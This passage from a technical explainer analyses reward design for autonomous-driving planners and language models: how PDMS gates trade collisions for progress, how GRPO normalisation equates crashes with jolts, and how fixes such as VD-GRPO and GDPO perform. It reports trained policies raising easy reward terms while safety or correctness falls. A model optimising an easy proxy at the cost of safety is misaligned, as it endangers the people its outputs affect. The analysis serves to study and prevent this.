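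A gate value of 0.5 weakens the protection further. If a car knocks over a traffic cone, NC halves the score instead of reducing it to zero. The final score depends on the other measures but cannot exceed 0.5, so in version 1 hitting a cone always scores below a faultless standstill.

### Trades across scenes

A gate is absolute only within its own scene. Let $G_i$ be the product of the gates in scene $i$ and $Q_i$ the weighted average of the other terms. The published score over $N$ scenes is

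$$\overline{\text{PDMS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\, Q_i$$

A new collision in scene $k$ sets $G_k$ to 0, which lowers the average by $Q_k/N$. If the other scenes together gain more than $Q_k$, the average still rises, as it did for version B in the invented comparison of two policies.

The size of the trade depends on how well the policy drives otherwise. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner, DrivoR, trained on the standard training set, has an NC of 98.9, a DAC of 98.3, an EP of 89.1 and a PDMS of 93.1 on the navtest scenes. If collisions and road departures are independent, DrivoR passes both gates in about 97.2% of the scenes. Its average score in those scenes is then 93.1/97.2, or 0.958, so one extra collision per hundred scenes lowers PDMS by 0.958 points. One point of EP gained in scenes that pass both gates raises PDMS by 5/12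 of a point, or 0.417, so a gain of about 2.3 points of EP offsets a loss of one point of NC.

| One point of | Changes PDMS by | Is worth this many points of EP |
|---|---|---|
| NC or DAC | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| TTC | 0.42 | 1 |
| EP | 0.42 | 1 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.4 |

If the reference planner covers 30 metres in a typical scene, 2.3 points of EP are about 70 centimetres. A policy that drives 70 centimetres further in each of a hundred scenes can have one more at-fault collision with no drop in PDMS. The extra progress that offsets the collision equals the full progress of 2.3 scenes, or about nine seconds of driving at the reference planner's pace.

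In the first stage of version 2, it takes somewhat more EP to offset a drop in NC. Each point of EP adds only 5/16 of a point (0.31) to the score, so if scenes without gate violations average 0.9, EP must rise 2.9 points to offset a one-point drop in NC.

A collision also lowers the score least where safe driving scores low. A crash lowers the score by 1 in an easy scene that the policy would otherwise complete perfectly, but by only 0.583 in a difficult scene where the only safe option is to wait. Passengers would presumably want more caution in the difficult scene.

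The second stage of version 2 weakens the gates again, because it averages scores over several synthetic views. With the default setting that Cao and colleagues chose, a view at the end of the first plan would get about 63% of the weight, and the views half a metre to either side about 18% each. A collision from one view removes only that view's share of the second-stage score. A zero in the first stage still makes the whole result zero.

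Averages of the sub-scores do not determine the total exactly. Putting DrivoR's average sub-scores into the formula gives 91.3, almost two points below its actual PDMS, probably because failures tend to occur in the same scenes. A car that hits another has usually also failed TTC, but the TTC failure does not lower the score further once NC is 0. A results table therefore cannot show exactly how much each regression lowered the total.

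Very different driving can also give the same total. In the comparison by Kirby and colleagues, PDM-Closed and the planner AutoVLA both have a PDMS of 89.1. PDM-Closed has a lower NC than AutoVLA (94.6 against 98.4) but a higher EP (99.9 against 81.9). It also does better on DAC and worse on TTC and comfort, so progress alone does not explain the tie.

Engineers choose how much weight each measure gets, and with some policies they can change the weights even after training. DrivoR generates several trajectories, predicts each sub-score separately and follows the trajectory with the best combined score. Kirby and colleagues point out that changing the weights in that combined score makes the same network drive more cautiously or make faster progress. A policy fine-tuned on a single scalar reward can't be adjusted this way, because training has already built the trade-offs into its behaviour.

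### When is a trade a mistake?

Driving anywhere means accepting some risk of a collision, so Knox and colleagues do not treat all trades as flaws. If a reward includes both fuel cost and collisions, saving fuel could in principle discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. They argue that with the right weights this would hardly ever happen, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel. Some trades between things people actually value can improve the overall result.

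The argument depends on the weights being right, and it is hard to defend accepting an at-fault collision in exchange for nine seconds of progress. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so the terms can be added without separate weights. Government agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving reward that worked this way, and some outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, would be hard to price. NAVSIM's collisions would also be hard to price, because NC does not record how severe they were.

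Knox and colleagues are more critical of reward shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving instead of its result. Shaping terms often correlate with good driving, but a policy that maximises them can sacrifice something more important. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. By this standard, lane keeping in EPDMS is a shaping term. TTC is harder to classify because a near miss injures no one, but it can frighten passengers, and frequent near misses suggest that a collision will eventually follow.

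### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks to find such problems and applied them to reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from their authors. Failing any of the first four checks in the table indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What Knox and colleagues found in driving research |
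|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the eight they studied closely discussed whether it was safe |
| Does the reward rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old |
| Can a policy exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing policy kept to the middle of the track because the reward encouraged it |
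| Is an outcome missing? | A reward for progress without passenger comfort, for example, could lead to harsh acceleration |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs, for example, both count damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | Only 1 of 10 papers fully described the reward, discounting, time step and end of an episode |

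Tuning the weights by trial and error can hide the other problems. A team trains a policy, dislikes how it drives, changes the weights and tries again until the result looks acceptable. The final weights suit the algorithm, amount of training and test roads used to tune them. They may work badly elsewhere, and nobody has checked what trades they imply.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two simple cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the drive that ends in a crash.

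A 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout in CARLA is typical. Every tenth of a second, it adds the car's speed in metres per second, up to 5, and subtracts a small time penalty. A collision subtracts 10, which the car regains in about 0.2 seconds at 5 m/s. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions about the route, a drive that ends in a crash scores about 600, while a parked car scores −50 because the time penalty accumulates.

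The remaining two rewards put the drives in the right order, so the third check asks how much risk they accept. Suppose a car can stay parked, with total reward $G_{\text{idle}}$, or set off and either arrive or crash. If it arrives with probability $p$, the two options have equal value when

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The solution for $p$ is the indifference point, and the reward favours setting off whenever the chance of arriving is higher than that. In an example by Knox and colleagues, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. This gives $p$ = 0.25, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost three out of four trips.

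To compare these rewards with human drivers, the authors converted each $p$ into kilometres per collision. They count each successful trip as one route length and each crash as half:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)\times \text{route length in km}$$

One of the two remaining rewards comes from work on crossing intersections with a blocked view. It subtracts 10 for a collision, adds 1 for success and includes a small time penalty. Its indifference point of 0.83 corresponds to a collision every 110 metres. The other reward, for driving among crowds, has an indifference point that corresponds to a collision every 1.02 kilometres. According to Knox and colleagues, even under this reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States would be acceptable.

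The comparison is rough. The researchers had to estimate several route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. They estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for US drivers aged 16–17 by 37 to account for the alcohol. The gaps are so large that errors in these assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. All nine rewards date from 2020 or earlier, so they illustrate early reward design for driving but provide little evidence about current systems.

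### The same test on PDMS

PDMS passes the second check, since a crash scores 0 and standing still scores 0.583. For the third, suppose a successful drive scores 1. The indifference point is

$$0.583 = p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0$$

so $p$ is 0.583. Standing still is worth the same as a gamble with a 42% chance of an at-fault crash. If a successful drive scores 0.95, which is more typical, the chance of a crash is 39%. EPDMS is somewhat stricter in a single stage, because standing still scores 0.688 and the chance of a crash falls to 31%. With 30-metre scenes, the conversion by Knox and colleagues gives about one collision every 57 metres for PDMS.

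These are calculations from the formulas, and nobody has measured a policy taking such gambles. The method also fits a four-second test less well than a complete trip, because a parked car in the work by Knox and colleagues never reaches its destination, while a car that waits in NAVSIM loses only four seconds and could set off immediately afterwards. The score leaves out both the progress the car could still make and everything that a crash would prevent.

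The reward by Selim and colleagues looks beyond the current plan and discounts future rewards by 1% for each tenth of a second. Assuming that progress is worth at most 1 per step, perfect driving from now on is worth 100. Perfect driving after a wait of 3.2 seconds is worth 72.5, and a crash is worth −5 with nothing afterwards. Waiting is therefore worth the same as driving on immediately with a 26% chance of a crash and a 74% chance of perfect driving. The equivalent crash risk in PDMS is 42%. If the alternative is never to move, which is worth 0, the indifference point rises to a 95% chance of a crash. An indifference point therefore means little unless it is clear what the car would otherwise do. Selim and colleagues also penalise their planner for straying from recorded behaviour, so the reward alone does not determine how much risk it takes.

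Several features of NAVSIM make the 42% less alarming. A car can stand still for the whole test only if it starts at rest. EP does not penalise waiting if the reference planner would move less than 5 metres, so a car held up in traffic loses nothing. Because traffic is replayed, the outcome of a scene is largely fixed, and the risk comes from what the policy cannot see or predict. The policy may misjudge that risk.

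Knox and colleagues consider a practical objection to stricter rewards. If the collision penalty is too large, a policy that still drives badly may learn that staying still is best. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually during training. Reinforcement fine-tuning already starts from such a policy, so the objection matters less here than it did for the older systems, most of which could not.

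In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a general framework for validating driving rewards and found only the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. They doubt that anyone can search for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving, and propose starting with software that generates critical traffic situations automatically. The crash comparison and the indifference point are much easier to apply because they need only the formula and a few assumptions about the drive. A team can calculate both before training begins.

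## What information does a single reward lose during training?

An average over many scenes can hide the ones that got worse, and fine-tuning can lose similar information before anyone tests the policy. When GRPO turns rewards into advantages, it can assign the same advantages to two groups of trajectories with very different rewards.

### A crash that counts no more than a jolt

Suppose a team trains on PDMS and samples four trajectories in each of two scenes. In the first scene, two trajectories are perfect and two break only the comfort limit, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.833 and 0.833. In the second, two are perfect and two crash, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

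GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The first group has a mean of 0.917 and a standard deviation of 0.083, while both figures are 0.5 for the second group. The failed drives therefore get

$$\text{jolt: } \frac{0.833-0.917}{0.083} = -1 \qquad\qquad \text{crash: } \frac{0-0.5}{0.5} = -1$$

The perfect drives get +1 in both scenes. The gate in PDMS reduces the reward for a crash to zero, but the division removes the difference between a crash and a jolt.

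The weights in the reward can cancel in the same way. If the designers cut the comfort weight to a hundredth of its value, the rough drives would score 0.998 instead of 0.833, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A weight affects the advantages only when at least two terms vary within the same group.

Progress benefits most from this, because EP is the only term in PDMS that varies continuously. Four drives often tie on the yes/no terms, but they rarely cover exactly the same distance. Suppose all four pass every test, and two of them drive 30 centimetres less than the others in a scene where the reference planner covers 30 metres. Those two get a reward of 0.996 instead of 1, and their advantages are again −1, the same as for a crash.

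Within a group, GRPO keeps the order of the rewards and the relative distances between them. If two drives are perfect, one is rough and one crashes, the advantages are 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 and −1.71, so the crash clearly ranks worst. GRPO loses how rewards compare between groups. This matters because the same network drives in every scene, and an update that makes it drive more boldly on open roads may also make it drive more boldly at a crowded junction. The relative size of the advantages from the two scenes helps determine which behavior the network learns.

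Subtracting the mean also loses information. If all four drives crash, every advantage is 0, just as it would be if all four were perfect, so the policy learns nothing from the reward in scenes where it always fails.

### Dividing every group by the same constant

Tang and colleagues had this problem when they fine-tuned their planner on nuPlan. After imitation training, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the rewards within those groups differed mainly because of lesser terms such as comfort. The advantages from safe and unsafe groups overlapped almost completely at the low end, while safe groups with tiny reward differences produced disproportionately large advantages.

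The way the planner adds up rewards over time may have contributed. It assigns a trajectory's progress and speed-limit scores to every half-second step, so a small difference in progress is counted each time, while a late collision affects only the last few steps.

Their remedy, variance-decoupled GRPO (VD-GRPO), still subtracts the group mean but divides by a fixed constant $c$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{c}$$

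Tang and colleagues used $c$ = 0.1, which makes the advantages in the example ±0.83 for the jolt and ±5 for the crash. A crash now counts six times as much as a jolt, as it does in PDMS. Results were stable for $c$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, which suggests that using one constant for every group matters more than its exact value.

VD-GRPO restores the relative weights set by the reward formula but does not improve them. A near miss would get ±2.1, so a crash would count only 2.4 times as much.

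VD-GRPO also cannot fully make up for how rare crashes are. Suppose every safe group looks like the jolt example and every unsafe group like the crash example. If 20% of the groups are unsafe, they supply 20% of the total size of the advantages under GRPO and 60% under VD-GRPO. If only 5% are unsafe, the shares are 5% and 24%. Tang and colleagues argue that safety stays dominant even late in training, but in the 5% case of this simplified calculation, the jolts together outweigh the crashes under VD-GRPO, even though each crash outweighs each jolt.

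The ablation comparing versions of the planner that differ in one component supports the remedy. With replayed traffic, plain GRPO raised the overall score from 85.61 to 88.65 but lowered the collision score from 94.83 to 93.87. VD-GRPO raised both, to 91.23 and 97.32. In reactive traffic, it also scored higher overall than plain GRPO, 90.04 to 88.35. By the end of training, 6.7% of the sampled groups contained a violation under GRPO and 4.7% under VD-GRPO.

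The differences in collisions come from only a few scenes. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 261 scenes. If so, plain GRPO did worse by the equivalent of two or three scenes, and VD-GRPO did better than plain GRPO by nine. The comparison also includes no measure of how much results vary across repeated training runs.

Plain GRPO raised progress by 2.47 points and speed-limit compliance by 3.08. Both are graded terms, on which drives seldom tie. Plain GRPO does not seem to have favoured comfort in practice, as the comfort score was 99.62 in all three versions and had almost no room to rise.

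### A second test on NAVSIM

In *NoRD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the same change on a much larger set of scenes. They trained a vision-language model on 80,000 NAVSIM samples and then fine-tuned it with PDMS as the main reward, sampling eight trajectories per scene. One version used GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, a variant from language-model research that leaves out the standard deviation.

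The table shows both experiments. The overall score is nuPlan's closed-loop score for Plan-R1 and PDMS for NoRD, so the two planners' overall scores are not comparable.

| Score | Plan-R1 before | GRPO | VD-GRPO | NoRD before | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 | 76.66 | 77.18 | 85.62 |
| Collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 | 96.45 | 91.89 | 97.56 |
| Drivable area | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 | 86.37 | 90.12 | 94.92 |
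| TTC | 90.04 | 91.57 | 95.02 | 90.37 | 80.13 | 93.53 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 | 71.58 | 80.06 | 79.30 |
| Comfort | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.97 | 99.96 | 100 |

In both cases, plain GRPO raised the total and progress but lowered the collision score. The version without the standard deviation scored higher than plain GRPO in total and on collisions, drivable area and TTC, but lower on progress. In NoRD, plain GRPO lowered the collision score by 4.56 points, equivalent to more than 500 additional collisions on a test set of about 12,000 scenes.

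Rawal and colleagues explain the failure differently from Tang and colleagues. They found that the policy drove straight roads reliably, so rewards in those groups hardly varied. On sharp turns and other complex manoeuvres, some samples succeeded and many failed, so rewards varied widely and averaged between about 0.2 and 0.65. Dividing by that large spread weakened the updates from these difficult scenes, and the share of scenes with average rewards in that range barely changed during GRPO training. They call this difficulty bias. Under PDMS, the two explanations mostly describe the same groups, because a large spread usually means some drives failed a gate and others did not.

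Plain GRPO does not always do this badly. Rawal and colleagues note that AutoVLA, a planner first trained on more than 212,000 samples with written reasoning, improved its score by about 9% with plain GRPO. Their version of GRPO also omits the penalty on drift and limits the size of updates differently, so the standard deviation may not explain the whole gap.

Training can also preserve the relative sizes without a fixed constant. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group mean when training the part of its planner that corrects positions. It then multiplies all the results in a batch by one factor, chosen to make the advantages as large overall as they would be under GRPO. In a batch with one jolt group and one crash group, this gives advantages of ±0.23 and ±1.40, so the crash again counts six times as much as the jolt. The planner's PDMS rose from 86.5 to 88.8 over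 the whole refinement process, which included several other changes, so the gain is only weak evidence about the effect of the scaling.

### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, where the designers add up several rewards before comparing the samples. The NVIDIA researchers tested their method on language models.

The paper's simplest case has two answers and two yes/no rewards. The first answer earns neither reward. If the second answer earns one of them, the totals are 0 and 1; if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal. (The values differ from the ±1 above because this calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of samples.)

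GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of sample $i$ on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they do not grow with the number of rewards. In the example, the answer that earns one reward still gets 0.71, but the answer that earns both gets 1.41.

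Normalising each reward separately can also distinguish samples whose totals are equal. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, proves that GRPO gives a sample the same advantage however its weighted total is divided among the rewards, while separate normalisation generally gives different advantages. In PDMS, a near miss at full progress and a drive with no progress both score 0.583. Suppose a group contains one perfect drive, two near misses and one drive that makes no progress. GRPO gives all three flawed drives an advantage of −0.58. Separate normalisation with the PDMS weights gives −0.18 to each near miss and −0.31 to the drive without progress.

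That distinguishes the failures, but on a questionable basis. The drive without progress gets the larger penalty only because its failure is rarer in this group. If the group had two drives without progress and one near miss, the near miss would get the larger penalty.

GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, but it can still lose some differences between samples. Liu and colleagues describe three samples that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and claim that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages although their totals are equal. The normalised values are non-zero for each reward, but with equal weights they sum to zero for each sample.

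In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. In one task, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and 80.66% of answers were correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.33% with GRPO. On programming problems with three rewards, both methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. GRPO was slightly ahead on a few individual benchmarks.

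### Separate normalisation and the crash

GDPO does not by itself make a crash count more than a jolt. The table compares the methods when two of four otherwise perfect drives fail in the way listed, with equal weights for separate normalisation and before any rescaling across the batch. In the jolt group, only comfort varies, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the crash group, only the collision term (NC) varies, with the same scores. Normalising the terms separately therefore gives ±1 in both groups, as GRPO does.

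| What the two worse drives do | Their reward | GRPO | VD-GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 30 cm less far | 0.996 | ±1 | ±0.02 | ±1 |
| Break the comfort limit | 0.833 | ±1 | ±0.83 | ±1 |
| Have a near miss | 0.583 | ±1 | ±2.1 | ±1 |
| Crash | 0 | ±1 | ±5 | ±1 |

A crash that also fails TTC would get −2 under separate normalisation, because two terms would count against it. Any other difference has to come from the weights. GDPO has an advantage over GRPO here because it applies the weights after normalising, so they no longer cancel. If the designers weight collisions ten times as heavily as comfort, a crash will count ten times as much as a jolt.

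PDMS has no weight for collisions, because NC is a gate. A team that normalises its terms separately has to replace the gate with a weighted term, and good scores on other terms can then make up for a crash. Suppose three drives brake hard, which halves their progress and breaks the comfort limit, while the fourth drives smoothly and crashes. If the reward normalises collisions, progress and comfort separately and adds them with equal weights, the fourth drive gets −1.73 for the collision, +1.73 for progress and +1.73 for comfort. Its total advantage is +1.73, so the update makes the crash more likely. With PDMS as the reward, GRPO would give the same drive an advantage of −1.73.

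### The pull towards easier objectives

Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to improve on whichever reward is easier to increase, even when this lowers the other. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Under both methods, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward fell.

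GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy seen with GRPO, but did not always eliminate it. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 55.4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, correctly, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. After training with GRPO, it answered 50.2% correctly, and 2.1% of its answers were too long. With GDPO instead, it answered 53.1% correctly, and 0.2% were too long.

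Lowering the weight of the easier reward had little effect unless the cut was large. When Liu and colleagues cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers relaxed the length limit more reliably.

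The models responded weakly to the reward weights partly because an advantage only reflects differences between answers in the same group. If a problem is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, correctness contributes nothing, and length may be the only difference left. GRPO then scales that difference to the same size whatever its weight, so the weight cancels out. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO's weights don't cancel in this way and its models also responded weakly to them. Even a small weight may be enough for an easy reward to reach its maximum within 500 training steps.

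The driving experiments fit this account, since progress was the term that plain GRPO raised when collisions got worse. VD-GRPO reduces the pull toward progress but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues retrained their planner with VD-GRPO several times, leaving out one reward term each time. Without the speed-limit term, progress rose from 91.94 to 98.02 and the collision score fell from 97.32 to 94.83, although collisions still cut the reward to zero. Without the progress term, the collision score rose slightly to 97.70, but progress fell to 68.95. Leaving out comfort lowered the comfort score by only 0.39 points.

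### When does removing the standard deviation help?

Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, on the tool-calling task. Accuracy was 29.26%, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO, and none of the answers had the correct format. They conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. In driving, however, Tang and colleagues got better results without the division, as did Rawal and colleagues.

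The shape of the reward probably explains much of the disagreement. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, notes that when designers add up rewards before normalising, the component with the largest variance can dominate. Dividing by the standard deviation limits this across groups, since a group that differs only in a minor component still gets full-sized advantages. Without the division, high-variance components also dominate across groups.

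In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness can change the total six times as much as format can. Similarly, a crash can lower the PDMS score six times as much as a jolt. Designers want this imbalance in driving because crashes should affect the score more. In tool calling, it gives format too little influence, since an answer in the wrong format may be useless.

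The models also had different starting points. Before fine-tuning, only 4.74% of the language model's answers had the correct format, so it had to learn the format almost from scratch in 100 training steps. The driving policies already avoided collisions in most scenes and mainly needed to keep and improve that ability.

If this explanation is right, the safety of removing the standard deviation depends on how the reward is scaled. Removing it suits a reward in which safety violations cause the largest swings, but would suit a plain sum of penalties much less if a long uncomfortable ride could incur as large a penalty as a collision, as in the reimplementation of GigaFlow's reward.

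### Separate normalisation in driving

Several driving papers from 2026 normalise each reward component separately. *HAD* criticises earlier planners for relying on one aggregated reward and gives each safety metric its own normalised reward and coefficient. *DriveWLA* normalises each NAVSIM measure within the group, takes a weighted sum of the results and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor that depends on how much PDMS varies in the group.

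Such a factor could restore part of the difference between a crash and a jolt. One common form is $s^2/(s^2+\tau)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of PDMS in the group and $\tau$ sets the strength. With $\tau$ = 0.05, this factor would shrink the advantages in the jolt group to 12% of their size and those in the crash group to 83%.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) compares GRPO, GDPO and a version that only subtracts the mean. Its reward combines compliance with traffic rules and closeness to the expert's action, but has no explicit term for comfort or completing the route. The comparison therefore cannot show how the three methods balance safety against comfort or progress.

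Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, used both GRPO and GDPO to train a vision-language model that watches traffic videos and chooses whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. Without the additional reasoning step that their study mainly examined, the GDPO version chose correctly in 13.4% of the cases where it should have stopped, compared with 17.9% for GRPO, and in 70.5% of the cases where it should have kept its speed, compared with 65.8% for GRPO. This result, from one model on one set of videos, gives no sign that separate normalisation makes a policy more cautious.

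Another approach takes safety out of the comparison. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to talk with dementia patients. They normalise the rewards for good care separately but give any conversation with a safety violation a fixed negative advantage, regardless of its other rewards.

*OWMDrive* (2026) applies a similar rule to driving. Any trajectory that fails NC or DAC gets an advantage of $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, and any other trajectory gets the larger of its normalised advantage and zero. In the crash group, the two perfect drives get +1 and the two crashes get $-\beta$. If all four drives crash, each still gets $-\beta$, whereas GRPO, VD-GRPO and GDPO would all give zero. In the jolt group, the smooth drives get +1 and the rough ones get 0. The update therefore never directly penalises a drive for being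 rough, however uncomfortable it is, and comfort can improve only because smoother drives become more likely.

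## Can the total score rise while safety or progress gets worse?

Yes, the planners of Tang and colleagues and of Rawal and colleagues both got higher total scores with plain GRPO while their collision scores got worse. In other cases the total falls too. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner with PDMS as the reward, and PDMS itself fell because the planner crashed so often. A second stage of training repaired most of the damage. The final model has a higher PDMS than an earlier version of the same planner, but it does worse on collisions, road departures and near misses.

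### Training on PDMS alone

*AutoDrive-P³* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner, which is built on a vision-language model with three billion parameters. The planner takes two seconds of video from three forward-facing cameras, lists the objects that matter, predicts what they will do and writes out a four-second path. In its detailed mode it also writes down its reasoning, but in its fast mode, which Ye, Sun and colleagues used, it gives only the answers.

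After imitation training, the planner had a PDMS of 87.8 and an EP of 81.7. It rarely crashed, but it tended to brake early and stop short of where the human driver had gone. Ye, Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO in a stage they call Run, making three passes through the training data and sampling eight trajectories per scene. They used PDMS as the reward for the path and added smaller rewards for the format of the answer and for detecting and predicting other road users.

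EP rose to 88.8, slightly above the 87.5 of the recorded human drivers. By the end of the stage, NC was 94.8, which means the planner caused a collision in about one simulated scene in twenty. DAC was 95.1 and TTC was 84.8. PDMS had dropped to 85.7, so the problem was visible in the total score.

Training a planner on PDMS can lower its PDMS. Ye, Sun and colleagues point out that EP carries 5/12 of the weight in the average and is the easiest part of PDMS to raise when the starting policy is cautious. The planner first learned to drive further, and it began to recover the safety it had lost only after EP levelled off. By then it was sampling mostly aggressive trajectories, so the best it could find was the least dangerous of them.

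Their version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which may have contributed. The results resemble those of Rawal and colleagues, but their total still rose because their planner left the road much less often after fine-tuning. In the Run stage, both gates got worse.

### The second stage

The second stage, called Walk, replaces PDMS with a reward that has no term for progress:

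$$R_{\text{Walk}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if NC} = 0 \text{ or DAC} = 0 \\ \text{NC} + \text{DAC} + R_{\text{end}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The endpoint reward $R_{\text{end}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the plan's last point gets farther from the last point of the human's path. A plan that passes both gates gets at least 1.5, even if it knocks over a traffic cone, and a plan that fails either gets 0. The drift penalty now compares the policy with the one from the end of the Run stage instead of the imitation-trained model, so it no longer pulls the policy back towards stopping short.

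After two passes with this reward, NC recovered to 98.6, DAC to 97.3 and TTC to 95.5. EP stayed at 88.9, and PDMS reached 91.8.

The loose endpoint reward may explain why progress was preserved. With the published settings, it stays at 1 until the endpoint error reaches 20 units, then drops by 0.2 for every further 10. If the unit is a metre, nearly every plan gets the full endpoint reward. Then, when all eight trajectories in a group are safe, their path rewards are equal, and the update doesn't favour a shorter or a longer drive. Nearly all the learning about the path would come from groups in which at least one trajectory crashed or left the road. This is an inference from the formula, although Ye, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a loose endpoint reward may not distinguish between plans.

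### Compared with the earlier recipe

Ye, Zhang and colleagues had trained the same planner with reinforcement learning for ten passes. The later paper describes their training recipe as starting with strict safety constraints and gradually relaxing them. The table compares that recipe's published scores with those of Run followed by Walk. Neither model is an update of the other.

The failure rate of a yes/no term is 100 minus its score, and the "failures" columns give the relative change in that rate. For NC and DDC, a score of 0.5 counts as half a failure.

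| Term | Version 1, earlier | Version 1, new | Failures | Version 2, earlier | Version 2, new | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 98.9 | 98.6 | +27% | 98.9 | 98.6 | +27% |
| DAC | 97.7 | 97.3 | +17% | 97.6 | 97.3 | +13% |
| DDC | not used | not used | | 98.9 | 98.7 | +18% |
| TLC | not used | not used | | 99.8 | 99.7 | +50% |
| TTC | 96.6 | 95.5 | +32% | 98.5 | 98.1 | +27% |
| LK | not used | not used | | 95.4 | 96.1 | −15% |
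| HC | not used | not used | | 98.3 | 97.5 | +47% |
| EC | not used | not used | | 80.6 | 78.3 | +12% |
| EP | 83.7 | 88.9 | | 86.8 | 92.8 | |
| Total | 90.2 | 91.8 | | 88.7 | 89.6 | |

A small drop in NC, from 98.9 to 98.6, means about 27% more at-fault collisions. On the roughly 12,000 test scenes, that is about 36 more scenes with a collision. There are also about 50 more road departures and 130 more near misses.

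These percentages are imprecise because the published scores have only one decimal place. The true increase in collisions could be from 17% to 38%, and the true increase in red-light violations, calculated here as 50%, could be close to zero. The scores also come from one trained model per recipe, so retraining might change differences this small.

In version 2, seven of the nine terms fell while the total rose by 0.9. All four gates were among the seven.

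Ye, Sun and colleagues give a formula that separates the two effects. Let $G_i$ again be the product of the gates in scene $i$ and $Q_i$ the weighted average of its other terms. If $s$ is the average of $G_i$, and $c$ is the average of $G_i Q_i$ divided by $s$, then the total score is $J = s\,c$, and the difference between two policies is

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})\,c_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{new}}\,(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}})$$

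The first part is the effect of passing the gates more or less often, and the second is the effect of driving better or worse in the scenes that pass. Multiplying the published NC and DAC gives an estimate for $s$ of 0.966 under the earlier recipe and 0.959 under the new one. By this estimate, the extra gate failures lowered PDMS by about 0.6 points, while better scores elsewhere, mainly on progress, raised it by about 2.2. Estimated the same way, 5.5 of the 6.1 points gained during the Walk stage came from the gates.

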